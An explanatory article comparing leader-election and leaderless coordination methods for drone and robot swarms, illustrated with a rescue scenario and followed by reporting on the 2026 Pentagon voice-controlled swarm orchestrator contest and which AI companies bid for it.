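Garcia-Molina was writing about computers, which can stop, but for an aircraft "halt" would have to mean suspending the task while the autopilot keeps it in the air.

A repaired machine runs the same procedure when it restarts. If E comes back, it finds no machine above it and takes the lead again. This keeps the algorithm simple, but if a loose power connector made E restart every minute, it would interrupt the whole group each time.

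The algorithm also needs a lot of messages, as *Leader Election in the Internet of Things* (2019) points out. If A, B, C and D all notice the loss at once, they send 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 enquiries before anyone replies. In a group of twenty, the other nineteen would send 190.

The greater danger is that radio links break the assumption about T. With E and A behind the ridge, D asks E whether it is working, hears nothing and takes command of B and C, while E still leads A. The group now has two commanders, even though every vehicle followed the procedure correctly. Stoller, in *Leader Election in Distributed Systems with Crash Failures*, adapted the algorithm for systems without a time limit on messages and found a flaw in Garcia-Molina's specification for them. But the proof applies to any adaptation, so a designer has to decide which requirement to relax.

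### Voting by majority

Raft, which Ongaro and Ousterhout designed for clusters of servers, relaxes the second by leaving machines without a leader if they cannot form a majority. Every machine stores a term number, which goes up with each attempt to elect a leader. Suppose E crashes while leading in term 7.

1. Each of the other vehicles has set its timer to a random length. D's happens to be the shortest and runs out first.
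2. D raises its term number to 8, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes.
3. A, B and C each have one vote in term 8, which goes to the first eligible candidate that asks. They vote for D.
4. D needs three votes, a majority of the original five. Its own and the first two replies are enough.
5. D immediately sends heartbeats, which restart the others' timers before they can call elections of their own.

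If B's timer had run out at almost the same moment as D's, A might have voted for B and C for D. With two votes each, neither would win. Both would wait another random interval, and the one whose timer ran out first would start term 9. Two candidates can't win the same term, because that would take six votes and the group has only five.

Raft also preserves decisions made before the crash. The leader records each decision in a shared log, for example that B takes strip 4. An entry becomes final, and the machines act on it, only after a majority have stored it. A candidate for leader needs votes from a majority, and any two majorities of five share at least one member, so at least one vote must come from a machine that has stored the entry. That machine will not vote for a candidate whose log is less up to date than its own, so the new leader's log always contains the entry.

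According to *D-CAST* (2024), when machines vote by radio for the first candidate whose request they receive, the candidate with the fastest and most reliable links is the most likely to win. This is useful because a planner needs good links. Poor reception, however, prolongs elections. *ESCAPE to Precaution against Leader Failures* (2022) reports simulations with message losses of up to 40 per cent, averaged over 1,000 runs, in which the losses made Raft's split votes much worse, especially in large groups. ESCAPE reduces the problem by giving the machines different priorities in advance and moving the highest priority to a machine with an up-to-date log.

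#### How many losses can a group survive?

A majority is the smallest whole number greater than half the group.

| Machines in the group | Votes needed | Losses it can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 |

When five machines split into three and two, the larger side can still elect a leader while the other waits. If four split into two and two, neither side has a majority, so neither can elect one. A group of four therefore tolerates no more losses than a group of three, and it can deadlock. A designer with four vehicles could give the operator's ground station a vote to make the number of votes odd.

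In general, a group needs 2f + 1 members to survive f losses. *SwarmRaft* (2025) uses the same formula for votes on whether the drones' reported positions are true. It has corrected false positions in a simulated group of 16 drones, seven of them faulty.

The majority is a share of the whole group, including machines that have fallen silent. If three of the five vehicles crash, the last two can't elect a leader, because they can't detect whether the other three have crashed or may be behind the ridge electing one of their own. Raft allows a group to change its list of members while a majority is still in contact. If the group removed E from the list after its crash, and did the same after each later loss, it could keep electing leaders until only two vehicles remained, provided there was enough time between losses to make each change.

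### Choosing the leader by score

The bully algorithm's numbers and Raft's random timers are unrelated to how well a machine would lead. According to *Toward Dual-Functional LAWN* (2025), designers typically choose a leader for its remaining battery, its position and the quality of its links to the followers, although the drones in the paper's own formations follow the drone in front. An election by score combines such measures into one number. For example, *Steady and Energy-Efficient Multi-Hop Clustering for Flying Ad-Hoc Networks (FANETs)* (2025) weights how many neighbours a drone has, how far away they are, and how much its speed, acceleration and remaining energy differ from theirs.

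Bhatt, Penumatsa and Kumar (2025), in *Hybrid MAC Protocol with Integrated Multi-Layered Security for Resource-Constrained UAV Swarm Communications*, give a simpler formula for swarms divided into clusters. The score of drone i is

S(i) = w_T · T(i) + w_E · E(i) + w_C · C(i)

and the drone with the highest score in its neighbourhood leads the cluster. All three measures run from 0 to 1:

- T(i) is trust, the share of the drone's recorded actions that followed the rules;
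- E(i) is energy, its remaining battery as a share of a full one;
- C(i) is connectivity, the number of drones it can reach directly divided by the number of other drones in the swarm.

The weights normally add up to 1, and the operators set them before the mission. The choice of weights can decide the election. Suppose E has crashed, and B and D both have a trust score of 0.9. B has 80 per cent of its battery and can reach two of the other three vehicles, while D has 30 per cent and can reach all three. With weights of 0.2 for trust, 0.6 for energy and 0.2 for connectivity, B wins by 0.79 to 0.56. If the weights for energy and connectivity are swapped, D wins by 0.84 to 0.74.

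The trust score gives older behaviour less weight. A drone with nine good actions and one bad one scores 0.9. After another bad action, it would score 0.82 if the old record still counted in full, but 0.45 if that record had faded to a tenth of its weight. A good record therefore doesn't keep a drone's score high for long once it starts to misbehave. Trust scores are a partial defence against machines that send false messages.

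Bhatt and colleagues simulated swarms of 20 to 100 drones and reported results for 100. Their system delivered 92 per cent of data packets, against 88 per cent for a standard routing method. When some drones deliberately dropped packets, it delivered 70 per cent, against 59 and 55 per cent for two other methods, and it identified about 80 per cent of those drones. The comparison has gaps where the other methods had no published figure, which suggests that the researchers took those numbers from earlier papers instead of running the methods themselves. They tested the formula together with a new radio schedule and encryption, so the results do not show how much the choice of leader contributed. They also did not measure how long it takes to replace a lost leader.

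Napoli and colleagues use battery charge alone. In their fleets, the leader passes on all messages to the ground station so that the others can save power. It calls an election when its battery falls below

B_T = B_0 · (1 − T/100)

where B_0 is the charge it had when it became leader and T is a percentage set in advance. With T at 60, a drone that took over with 5,000 milliampere-hours hands over at 2,000. The leader asks the others for their charge, picks the highest and announces the result. If the next leader starts with 3,000, it will hand over at 1,200, after using only 1,800. Elections therefore become more frequent as the fleet runs down.

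In simulation, clusters with a leader lasted longer than those in which every drone contacted the ground station directly. Lowering T produced more elections and messages but hardly changed how long the drones lasted. The benefit of clustering depends on radio using a large share of the battery. The leader in the PoHAR tests drew about 600 to 650 milliwatts, roughly twice as much as a follower, but the difference is tiny compared with what an aircraft's motors use. The design also relies on the outgoing leader to run the election, so it cannot replace a leader that crashes.

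Neither formula includes computing power, which may matter most for E's post. Napoli and colleagues mention a 2023 study that scored drones on processor and memory use, but they say its method suits only fleets of similar drones. In a weighted sum, C's full battery could make up for its weak processor, and C would then be chosen for a job it could not do. It would be safer to set a minimum for computing power and score only the vehicles that meet it.

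Scores are also hard to combine with voting. Ongaro and Ousterhout first planned to rank Raft's candidates and have lower-ranked ones withdraw in favor of higher-ranked ones. If the highest-ranked machine failed, a lower-ranked one had to step in, but doing so too early could set back an election already in progress. Every fix produced new problems, so they switched to random timers. One compromise is to let higher-scoring candidates start sooner. Similarly, in Garcia-Molina's second election method, low-priority machines wait longer before trying to recruit the others.

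All of this assumes that the candidates can compare scores. Karpov and Karpova simulated robots that could talk only to their immediate neighbours. Each robot began by voting for itself, with a weight equal to its number of neighbours, and could switch to a neighbour's candidate if that candidate had more support. A compact group agreed in six steps. A group of two clumps joined by two narrow bridges took 51 steps, and at one stage the clumps swapped candidates. They could not prove that the voting always ends, and no robot can tell from its neighbours alone whether voting has ended, so a robot may act on the result too soon and follow the wrong leader.

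### When the group splits

At the ridge, Raft lets B, C and D elect a new leader. On the other side, E still acts as leader of term 7, but it cannot get a new decision stored on three machines, so A carries out no new orders from it. The two aircraft can still finish the strips they already have. But if E's camera picks up the missing patrol, E cannot send A down for a closer look, even though both are in working order and no other machine is nearby.

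Bychkov's three-level search-and-rescue architecture, published in July 2026, works the opposite way. Each vehicle controls its own movements at the lowest level, groups coordinate at the middle level, and an "executive" sets the strategy at the top. If the swarm splits, every cut-off subgroup elects its own local executive. E could therefore send A to look at the patrol at once, but D might meanwhile send B to search the strip that A has just finished.

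Every group in Bychkov's design keeps a copy of a shared task board. The copies use a conflict-free replicated data type, which lets separately edited copies be merged in any order with the same result. If E's side marks strip 2 as searched and D's side marks strip 5, the merged board shows both. But merging can't undo what the vehicles did in the meantime. If both sides searched strip 3, the second search has already used battery power, and if both sent a carrier to the same patrol, another patrol may still be waiting for water.

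Bychkov does not specify how a subgroup holds its election. How much a local executive would have to decide is also unclear, because elsewhere in the paper the strategic level shuts down when groups lose contact, and they continue with their last strategy. The design is untested, so there are no results to compare with Raft's.

*Exploiting Aggregate Programming in a Multi-Robot Service Prototype* (2026) gives a simple rule for robots that regain contact. If a break in communications has left two robots with the same task, the one with the higher score keeps it and the other becomes available for new work. This is good enough for a duplicated search, but it would work less well if the two sides had made incompatible plans, for example if E's side had called off the delivery and D's side had sent C to make it.

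Garcia-Molina's second election method combines the two approaches. Any set of machines that can communicate may form a group with its own leader, and the leaders regularly invite other groups to merge with theirs. If five machines lose their leader, they might first form a group of three and a group of two, which then merge. Each group can keep a history of its membership, which helps the new leader find unfinished or conflicting work. Certain restricted operations need a majority of all the machines in the system, so at most one group can carry them out.

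For the rescue mission, this would allow both sides of the ridge to keep searching, while only a side with three vehicles could release a delivery. The designer or the human commander would choose which actions to restrict. Duplicating a search does little harm, so there is little reason to make it wait for a majority, but a supply run is hard to call back. However, a majority rule counts vehicles regardless of what they carry. If C were behind the ridge with E, the supplies would be on the side with only two vehicles, and neither side could release the delivery.

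Time also passes between checking for a majority and acting, so D may count three vehicles and then lose contact with B before it gives the order. Garcia-Molina therefore requires a two-phase commit, in which the leader first asks the members whether they are ready and gives the final order only after they all agree.

### When the old leader comes back

Suppose E flies out from behind the ridge an hour later and sends C a new route. E's message carries term 7, and C has already recorded term 8, so C rejects it. C replies with the higher number, and E becomes a follower when it receives the reply. No one has to work out which leader is better or what happened behind the ridge. Whether a person should also have to approve the new leader is a separate question.

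Term numbers alone let a vehicle choose between rival leaders only if no more than one leader can win each term, which requiring a majority ensures. If every subgroup may elect its own leader, both sides of the ridge might reach term 8, and C could not choose between them. Garcia-Molina's groups avoid this by combining a counter with the leader's identification number, so no two groups share a number. Vehicles can then tell which group an order came from, but the leaders must still agree on which group absorbs the other.

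A term number protects only machines that have received the new term, and A, behind the ridge, has not. Under Raft this does little harm, because A waits until a majority has stored an order before acting on it. Many robot systems are simpler and have each vehicle obey its leader at once. In such a system, A would keep following E for as long as the two were cut off together.

A lease limits how long this can last. The leader receives authority for a fixed period, say ten seconds, and must renew it with a majority before it runs out. When E loses contact with B, C and D, it can no longer renew, so it must stop giving orders within ten seconds. The machines that granted the lease must not elect anyone else until it expires. If E puts the expiry time on each order, A can reject any that arrive after that time without hearing from the other side of the ridge.

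Term numbers are still needed when the group uses a lease. E's computer might check that the lease is valid, freeze for two seconds and then send an order that is out of date. B, C and D will reject the order because of its term number, even if they cannot reliably check the time.

The lease length involves the same compromise as the timeout. With a ten-second lease, the group may have to wait nearly ten seconds for a new leader after a crash, during which an aircraft at 15 metres a second flies up to 150 metres. With a one-second lease, a brief fade in the radio signal could remove a healthy leader. The machines' clocks must also run at nearly the same speed. If E's clock runs 1 per cent slow, E will stop about a tenth of a second late on a ten-second lease, so the others need to wait a little longer than the lease before they elect a successor. Ongaro and Ousterhout designed Raft so that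 its safety would not depend on timing, which means a faulty clock can delay an election but cannot produce two leaders in the same term. With leases, a clock that is slow enough can leave A following E after D has taken over.

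## Does a group need a lead machine at all?

Heartbeats, term numbers and leases exist because a group can lose its lead machine. A group that never had a lead machine doesn't need them, but it still has to keep two vehicles from taking the same job and make sure the important jobs get done.

The usual argument for a lead machine is consistency. If E holds all the reports, it can check that every strip has exactly one searcher before it sends any orders. A group with a lead machine is also easier to program. In a leaderless group, engineers have to write rules for individual robots that together produce the result they want from the whole group. Zhu, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Self-organizing nervous systems for robot swarms*, note that even experienced researchers often need long trial and error to find such rules, and that combining two working sets is also hard. Oğuz (2025), in *Resilient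 coordination in aerial robot swarms*, adds that the difficulty grows with the swarm's size and speed, since fast aircraft can change their situation before their neighbours have agreed on it.

A lead machine can also reduce radio traffic. In a group of twenty, nineteen reports to the leader and nineteen orders back make 38 messages. If every vehicle instead sent a separate message to every other, there would be 380. Broadcasting cuts that to twenty transmissions, but each vehicle still has to process nineteen messages. An operator who wants to know how the search is going can also query the leader alone, because it has information from the whole group.

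One argument against a lead machine is that the group depends on it. E can crash, and because its radio handles all 38 of those messages, it can become a bottleneck. An opponent who works out which aircraft is E knows which one matters most. Movement alone may give it away, for example if the others always turn just after it does. Zheng, Panerati and colleagues (2019), in *An Adversarial Approach to Private Flocking in Mobile Robot Teams*, trained flight controllers against a program designed to identify the leader from the robots' paths. The robots still flocked well, and the leader became harder to identify. *Hiding Leader's Identity in Leader-Follower Navigation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a similar result for a team that had to reach a goal. In both cases the observer had only the robots' paths, so a planner that exchanges messages with every other vehicle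 might still stand out by its radio traffic.

A formation can also do without a leading aircraft. In *Flocking behavior for dynamic and complex swarm structures*, Pita-Romero, Arias-Perez and colleagues (2026) have each drone keep its place relative to a calculated point that moves along the route. All the drones are then equally important, and the formation can gain or lose members in flight. However, their experiments used a centralised scheme, so there was still a planner, though it was not one of the aircraft in the formation.

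Removing the leader also doesn't stop a single machine from ruining the mission. Oğuz, Garone and colleagues (2025) write in *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* that leaderless swarms cope much better with robots that fail completely than with robots that fail partly. One robot that sends false information can severely disrupt the rest, because its neighbours pass on what they receive.

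### A place in the queue

The simplest leaderless design fixes the order of machines and jobs before launch. Each machine has a number and each job has a rank, so machine 1 takes job 1, machine 2 takes job 2, and so on. No machine has to plan or negotiate. A British missile system that entered service more than twenty years ago worked down a list of priorities in this way, according to The Straits Times.

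In a plain queue, if machine 2 crashes, job 2 stays undone. Russian V2U attack drones reportedly deal with this by having each drone watch the one ahead of it and take over its job if it sees it fail. The drones have wings of different colours, which correspond to places in the queue.

The weakness is that a drone may lose sight of a predecessor that is still working and move up the queue, drawing the drones behind it along. Suppose five aircraft used this rule to search five strips, ranked by how likely the patrol is to be there. A cloud hides aircraft 1 from aircraft 2, which moves to strip 1. Aircraft 3 sees strip 2 empty and moves there, and 4 and 5 each move up in turn. Two aircraft are now searching strip 1 and none is searching strip 5.

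The newspaper gives no figures for how often this happens to the V2U. A short radio message from aircraft 1 would prevent it, but a fixed queue is attractive because it can work without radio.

### Claims that fade

In October 2016, three F/A-18 fighters released 103 small Perdix drones over China Lake, California. William Roper, who directed the Pentagon office behind the test, said that "the swarm has no leader" and could adapt to drones entering or leaving, because every Perdix communicated with every other. With 103 drones, that is 5,253 pairs. The Department of Defense (2017) credited the drones with collective decision-making and "self-healing", but its announcement gave no figures for how many dropped out or how quickly the others adjusted. The most specific results it reported were about the hardware, which survived ejection at Mach 0.6 and minus 10 degrees Celsius. The test is an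 early example of a large leaderless group in the air, but it offers little evidence about how well the drones coordinated.

*Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (Horaira, 2026) gives such figures, though only from simulation. The drones must take up positions that form a picture, as in a light show, but without a script that assigns each drone its place. The positions are ranked, like the jobs in the V2U's queue, but the drones are not, so any drone may claim any position. Horaira ranks the positions so that filling the top ten, or the top twenty, always gives an evenly spread version of the picture. The drones therefore never need a count of how many are left.

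Each drone keeps a table with one entry per position, recording which drone claims it, how strong the claim is and when the claimant last renewed it. A drone renews its own claim at every tick, the simulator's unit of time, and broadcasts its table to any drones in radio range, which copy the newer entries and pass them on. A claim with strength s at its last renewal has faded t ticks later to

s · 2^(−t/h)

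where h is the half-life. After about seven half-lives the drones ignore it. A crashed drone stops renewing its claim, so its position becomes free without any machine announcing the loss.

Horaira proves two lemmas about these claims. According to one, a destroyed drone's claims disappear from every survivor's table within a fixed time, regardless of how many messages are lost or how the drones are connected. Only the claimant can update the time on a claim. Other drones copy that time unchanged, so passing on a destroyed drone's claim does not delay its removal.

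The other lemma concerns two drones that hold current claims to the same position. If each receives the other's table in the same tick, and no third drone nearby has claimed the position, exactly one of them gives it up, because both apply the same rule to the same two claims. A clearly stronger claim wins. If the claims are similar in strength, the closer drone wins, and the lower identification number breaks a tie. If half of all messages are lost, both tables get through in only a quarter of the ticks, but the drones have a 94 per cent chance of resolving the conflict within ten ticks. When only one table arrives, both drones may keep the position, or both may leave it, until the next full exchange.

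#### How well it works

Horaira mostly tested 34 drones with 34 positions and compared them with a central planner that knew everything at once and had no communication overhead. No real lead machine could do as well. When one message in ten was lost, the leaderless drones formed the picture in a median of 104 ticks, against 95 for the planner. In the hardest setting, half the messages were lost, radio range was very short and each drone could see only part of the picture. The drones still succeeded in 95 per cent of 240 runs, or 99 per cent with a better set of tuned parameters. In a stricter test of this setting, with a limit of 800 ticks, switching off fading cut the success rate from 78 to 24 per cent, because a mistaken claim could then block a position permanently.

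Repairs were much slower than with the planner. After half the drones vanished, the survivors took a median of 186 ticks to refill 90 per cent of the most important positions, compared with 27. They spent about 79 of those ticks waiting for the lost drones' claims to fade. A shorter half-life would speed this up but, like a shorter heartbeat timeout, would cause more false alarms. A version of the consensus-based bundle algorithm with fading claims needed only 128 ticks and formed the picture about as reliably. Horaira therefore credits the fading claims and the tuning, not his design's ant-inspired random choice of positions.

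The leaderless group did better than the planner in some tests. With ten spare drones waiting nearby, it filled the gaps left by a 25 per cent loss in a median of 37 ticks, against 64 for the planner. When drones kept failing and joining throughout a run, the leaderless group kept 84 to 85 per cent of the important positions filled, against 86 per cent for the planner. The leaderless group also drew the picture more accurately, because the planner reassigned the whole group after each change and kept many drones in transit.

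The method also formed pictures with 300 drones in all 24 runs, but the simulation did not limit how much data a radio could carry. Each broadcast includes an entry for every position, and drones in larger swarms have more neighbours within range. A drone heard about 17 neighbours in a swarm of 34 and 37 in a swarm of 300, so it would read about 600 entries per tick in the smaller swarm and 11,000 in the larger. That is about nineteen times as many entries for a swarm nine times the size.

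The simulated drones flew in two dimensions, sensed nearby drones' positions exactly and were interchangeable. These assumptions suit searching strips of ground fairly well but suit a delivery less well, because nothing in the method would stop two carriers on opposite sides of the ridge from setting out on the same supply run.

### A leader that any robot can replace

Zhu and colleagues tried to get the convenience of central planning without depending on any particular planner. In their design, which they call a self-organising nervous system, robots form a temporary hierarchy led by one machine, the "brain".

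1. Every robot starts as the leader of a group of one.
2. When robots from two groups come near each other, each tries to recruit the other. The one whose group has the lower quality score gives way and joins the other group, bringing its own followers. The score is random unless the designer ties it to the mission.
3. Sensor reports pass up the hierarchy from robot to robot, and instructions pass down. Even the leader exchanges messages only with robots nearby.
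4. If a link breaks, the robot below the break becomes the leader of everything beneath it. If the two groups meet again, they can merge.

This replaces a lost leader without a vote or a majority. As in Bychkov's design, the robots on each side of the ridge would continue under their own leader and might duplicate the other side's work.

The researchers ran four missions in a laboratory arena with eight real robots, a mix of small wheeled machines and quadcopters. The robots had no satellite navigation or remote control. They crossed a field of obstacles, changed formation as the walls around them narrowed, and chose the wider of two openings in a wall. In the fourth mission, part of the group split off to find a missing robot, brought it back and rejoined the rest. The researchers ran each mission at least five times, and the robots completed every trial.

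When the robots were choosing an opening, a robot that learned the width of one left its group and raised its score according to that width. The robot that had found the widest opening therefore won the contest for recruits and became the leader. Battery charge and radio links, which decide many score-based elections, played no part.

Zhu and colleagues tested larger groups in simulation, where groups of up to 125 robots completed the wall mission. They also timed how long groups of up to 250 took to form a hierarchy. Every trial with up to 125 robots finished in time, but about 5 per cent of trials with between 125 and 220 robots did not, and the failure rate rose to about 20 per cent from 220 upwards. Message traffic almost stopped growing at around 50 robots and stayed below 0.6 kilobytes per robot per step. This is good evidence against a bottleneck at the leader, which deals directly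 only with the robots just below it.

In the fault tests, the researchers remotely shut down a real lead robot, and another robot immediately took its place. In simulations with 65 robots, each had a one-in-three or two-in-three chance of failing, and the survivors reorganised and continued in all 100 trials. After the whole group lost vision or radio for up to 30 seconds, it re-formed every time and left behind at most three robots. Losing a quadcopter did more lasting damage in the real arena. The wheeled robots see only through the quadcopters' cameras, so some of them were cut off when a quadcopter failed, and a robot that takes over as leader does not replace the lost equipment.

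All these faults made robots or links stop working, and none made a robot send false information. Oğuz and colleagues later addressed part of that gap. In their design, each robot sets up a backup path to the leader in advance and compares the data from the two paths. If the difference is too large to be noise, the robot switches to the backup until the fault clears. They tested this on formations of 20 robots with intermittently wrong position data. The method assumes that the leader has no faults, so it does not protect the group from a faulty leader.

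A lead robot can quickly spread an error to the whole group. In *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms* (2025), Zhu, Dorigo and Heinrich gave a group of robots no instructions for avoiding obstacles. When the group got stuck, the lead robot described the situation to a language model, DeepSeek R1, asked for better code and sent the reply to every robot. This worked in a demonstration with six real robots and in 17 of 20 simulated trials with 34 robots. In the other three trials, the new code removed the leader's means of detecting stuck robots, and the group left some behind. The request was simple to make because one robot had information about the whole group, but in those three trials every robot ran the faulty code without any check. The researchers suggest permanently protecting some code from such updates.

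### Conditions that favour each design

Both a central planner and the temporary hierarchy can handle far more than a few dozen vehicles, so at that scale size alone rarely decides which is better. Size matters more for its effect on radio links. The Straits Times reported in 2026 that some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are still two or three years away, largely because the mesh networks through which drones share data are hard to scale up. For five vehicles in good contact, a planner and an agreed successor are simpler than a hierarchy and repair losses faster than fading claims do. A hierarchy that rebuilds itself is more useful when there are fifty vehicles that keep splitting up and meeting again.

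Poor links weaken the case for a leader, because it has to plan from old reports. They also limit how quickly claims should fade. In Horaira's most extreme radio test, with the shortest range and 80 per cent of messages lost, claims that never expired did best, succeeding in 97 per cent of runs against 77 per cent for his main fading design. With fading claims, drones that receive almost no messages soon drop claims that are still good. A queue fixed before launch relies even less on messages. It suits a group that expects almost no contact, as long as the machines can see each other or duplicated work does little harm.

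Jobs can differ in how much consistency they need, so one mission can combine the designs. The search needs only a good enough answer, so A, B and D could divide the strips using fading claims. C has the only supplies, so it could wait for an order from the operator or from a lead machine that a majority has confirmed.

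## How is a human order turned into assignments?

Suppose C's supply run begins at six in the evening, when all five vehicles are ready to leave and the operator says, "Find the patrol and get water to them by dark. Stay clear of the village. Finding them comes first." The order contains an aim, a deadline, a limit and a priority. Allocation methods can't use these as spoken, because they need a list of jobs, a score for each vehicle in each job, and a number for each job's priority.

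The phrase about the village is ambiguous. The operator means that C should not drive through the crowded streets and has no objection to aircraft overhead, but the software receives only the words of the order.

1. The software translates the order into tasks and limits. It divides the search area into ten strips, gives D the relay job, plans a supply run for C and sets the deadline at sunset. It also draws a closed zone around the village and applies it to every vehicle. Strips 4 and 5 lie inside the zone, so it drops them.
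2. A planner checks whether the group can do all this within the limits. Every route avoids the zone, the batteries will last and C can arrive before sunset, so the plan passes. The planner compares routes with the zone on the map, not with what the operator had in mind.
3. The group allocates the strips among A, B and E. If a strip takes 12 minutes, three aircraft need 48 minutes for ten strips but only 36 for eight. By the software's own measure, the misreading has improved the plan.
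4. The operator sees eight coloured strips, a route for C and an early finishing time. Two blank strips beside a village are easy to overlook.

If the patrol has taken shelter in the village, the group will finish on time and report that it found nobody. The operator would have a good chance of catching the mistake before take-off if the screen showed that strips 4 and 5 would go unsearched, and why.

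The software could also make the opposite mistake and apply the limit only to C when the operator wanted everything kept away because someone in the village was shooting at aircraft. The group might then lose A.

The software could ask which meaning the operator intended, but explaining every phrase could take the operator as long as planning the mission by hand. It could instead ask only when the possible meanings lead to different plans. "By dark" could mean sunset or the end of twilight, but if C can arrive before sunset, the software doesn't need to ask which. The two meanings of "stay clear" produce different searches, so it would ask about that phrase.

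### Menus, plays and plain language

With a menu, the operator would have selected C and marked the village as closed to it, leaving no phrase to misread. But the operator would also have had to set an area or route for each of the other vehicles, and change several of those settings when a vehicle was lost.

A play is a plan that engineers write in advance and leave partly blank, much as a sports team rehearses a move and then calls it by name. A search-and-supply play might have blanks for the search area, the deadline, any closed zones and which vehicles must stay out of them, and whether searching or delivering matters more if the group can't do both. The operator must fill in these blanks before launching the mission, and engineers can test the play beforehand with thousands of different values. But a play covers only what the engineers foresaw. For example, it may have no blank for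 a warning from headquarters that a ford will become impassable for C once it rains.

Plain language can express such a condition at once. When the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced the American orchestrator contest (DIU, 2026), it quoted Lieutenant General Frank Donovan as wanting people to command in ordinary words, "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors". At the time, Donovan directed the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which helped launch the contest.

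Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) quotes two sample orders from the guidance for companies. One puts craft 1 to 5 "in echelon left", a standard formation, and a menu could handle it nearly as well. The other is for vehicles to hold position, save battery and wait for more instructions unless a threat crosses a named line. This order is harder because the software has to decide what counts as a threat and whether a quadcopter may land, since hovering uses a lot of power.

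Even one word can be ambiguous. The Next Web's example of the contest's task is software converting the spoken word "left" into a digital instruction. If the operator is facing the vehicle, the operator's left is the vehicle's right.

Breaking Defense points out that most people can speak an order faster than they can type it, and that troops in combat want their hands and eyes free. But it also warned in January 2026 that AI handled voice less well than text.

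A designer can combine the methods by having a language model choose a play and fill in its blanks from the spoken order. The software prompts the operator for any blank the order doesn't settle. The operator then checks a short form instead of an open-ended plan, and the vehicles still follow a procedure that engineers have tested. The ford would still be a problem, because the model could fill in only the blanks that the play provides.

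### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

On 13 January 2026, DIU, DAWG and the US Navy launched a contest with up to $100 million in prizes for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that would turn voice, text or touch into instructions for a mixed fleet. According to NextGen Defense, companies had to supply only software, and it had to fit existing vehicles with little modification and work without cloud access.

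The organisers planned a series of short development rounds, called sprints, each harder than the last. Companies had until 25 January to apply and could not join later. Those selected had to be ready for testing within ten days, and any company that failed a sprint was eliminated. DIU promised that companies that performed well would move straight into follow-on contracts.

DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge* (2026) describes a six-month challenge with five phases, beginning with code alone and ending with live demonstrations. The later phases include "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination". DIU said in its announcement that the software would affect the fleet's lethality, so the organisers intended it for more than scouting and supply.

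The guidance also required the software to show operators realistically which links were working and what the vehicles were doing by themselves, "preventing false assumptions of control". If D's relay failed during the search, for example, showing A moving smoothly along its planned path would be misleading. The screen should show when A last reported and what A will do without further orders.

On 19 November 2026, ten months after the launch, the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced. The contest had evidently outlasted its six-month schedule. ExecutiveGov reports that evaluators tested each entry live and considered whether it reduced the operator's workload and could integrate different vehicles. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) names no competing companies and gives no test figures. The announcement does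 not state how many vehicles one operator directed or how often the software misinterpreted an order. The department said it would publish the results when the challenge ended.

The official quoted in November was Max Strasiser, chief operating officer of Project Agincourt. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created the project on 30 September to prepare for a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. In the latest news of the project, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported new deadlines for setting up the command on 2 December. No results from the orchestrator challenge had surfaced by then.

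### What the AI companies offered

Most of what is known about the AI companies' part in the contest comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg and from documents its reporters saw.

OpenAI took part in a Pentagon drone swarm challenge as a partner of two selected defence technology companies. Two people quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) said its technology would only translate commanders' voice commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. Bloomberg reviewed one of the two bids, from a team led by Applied Intuition, and found OpenAI's technology under "mission control". An OpenAI spokesperson said that any support would stay within the company's usage policies. According to StartupTalky's *OpenAI Selected for Voice-Control Technology in US Drone Swarm Challenge*,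 a representative also said that OpenAI had not submitted its own proposal and would play a minimal part in the challenge.

SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI also won a place in the competition. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* says they were reportedly working on the whole project, which would involve much more than translation.

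Anthropic applied to a drone swarm contest but was not selected, according to *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV. One person said the company had proposed using its model Claude to translate a commander's intent and coordinate the fleet, but not for autonomous targeting or weapons decisions. People could have monitored and stopped the system. Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, declined to comment on the bid. Bloomberg could not establish why the bid failed.

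Google passed the selection but withdrew on 11 February. Records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) indicate that an internal ethics review came before the decision. Google officially cited a lack of resources, and a spokesperson quoted in BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* said the company wanted to focus on work where its models were most effective. BGR also lists Palantir among the companies that advanced.

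Several defence officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should only translate commands, not control the drones. This would keep a language model away from the flight controls, but translation also involves decisions about the mission. If the operator adds "and make sure we stay in touch", the model has to turn that into a priority for the relay job, perhaps 1 or 2. In the earlier three-vehicle example, a 2 would rank contact above the delivery and leave the patrol without water once A was lost.

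### A language model on every drone

*RALLY* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives language models a much larger part. Each drone uses a language model to choose where to fly, and a small trained network assigns the drone one of three roles. No operator gives orders during the flight. Instead, the researchers wrote the aim into the model's instructions. Eight drones must cover two target points in clusters of at least three, while a hostile vehicle chases the nearest such cluster.

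The roles differ in how a drone treats its neighbours' choices:

- a commander picks the target that is best for itself and sticks to it;
- a coordinator balances its own gain against the team's, and gives way to a commander when necessary;
- an executor follows a coordinator, but can fall back on its own choice.

RALLY instructs the machines in the other two roles to take account of a commander's choice. Unlike a usual lead machine, a commander doesn't plan for the others, and one swarm can have several commanders at once.

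Every 50 steps of the simulation, each drone makes a new decision.

1. The drone's software describes in words the positions of the drone, the pursuer and any teammates within three metres. The language model replies with a target and a suggested role. Its instructions recommend commander for a safe drone near a target, coordinator for one that is closer to the pursuer than its neighbour is, and executor for one facing a dilemma.
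2. The trained network sets the role. It can overrule the model's suggestion.
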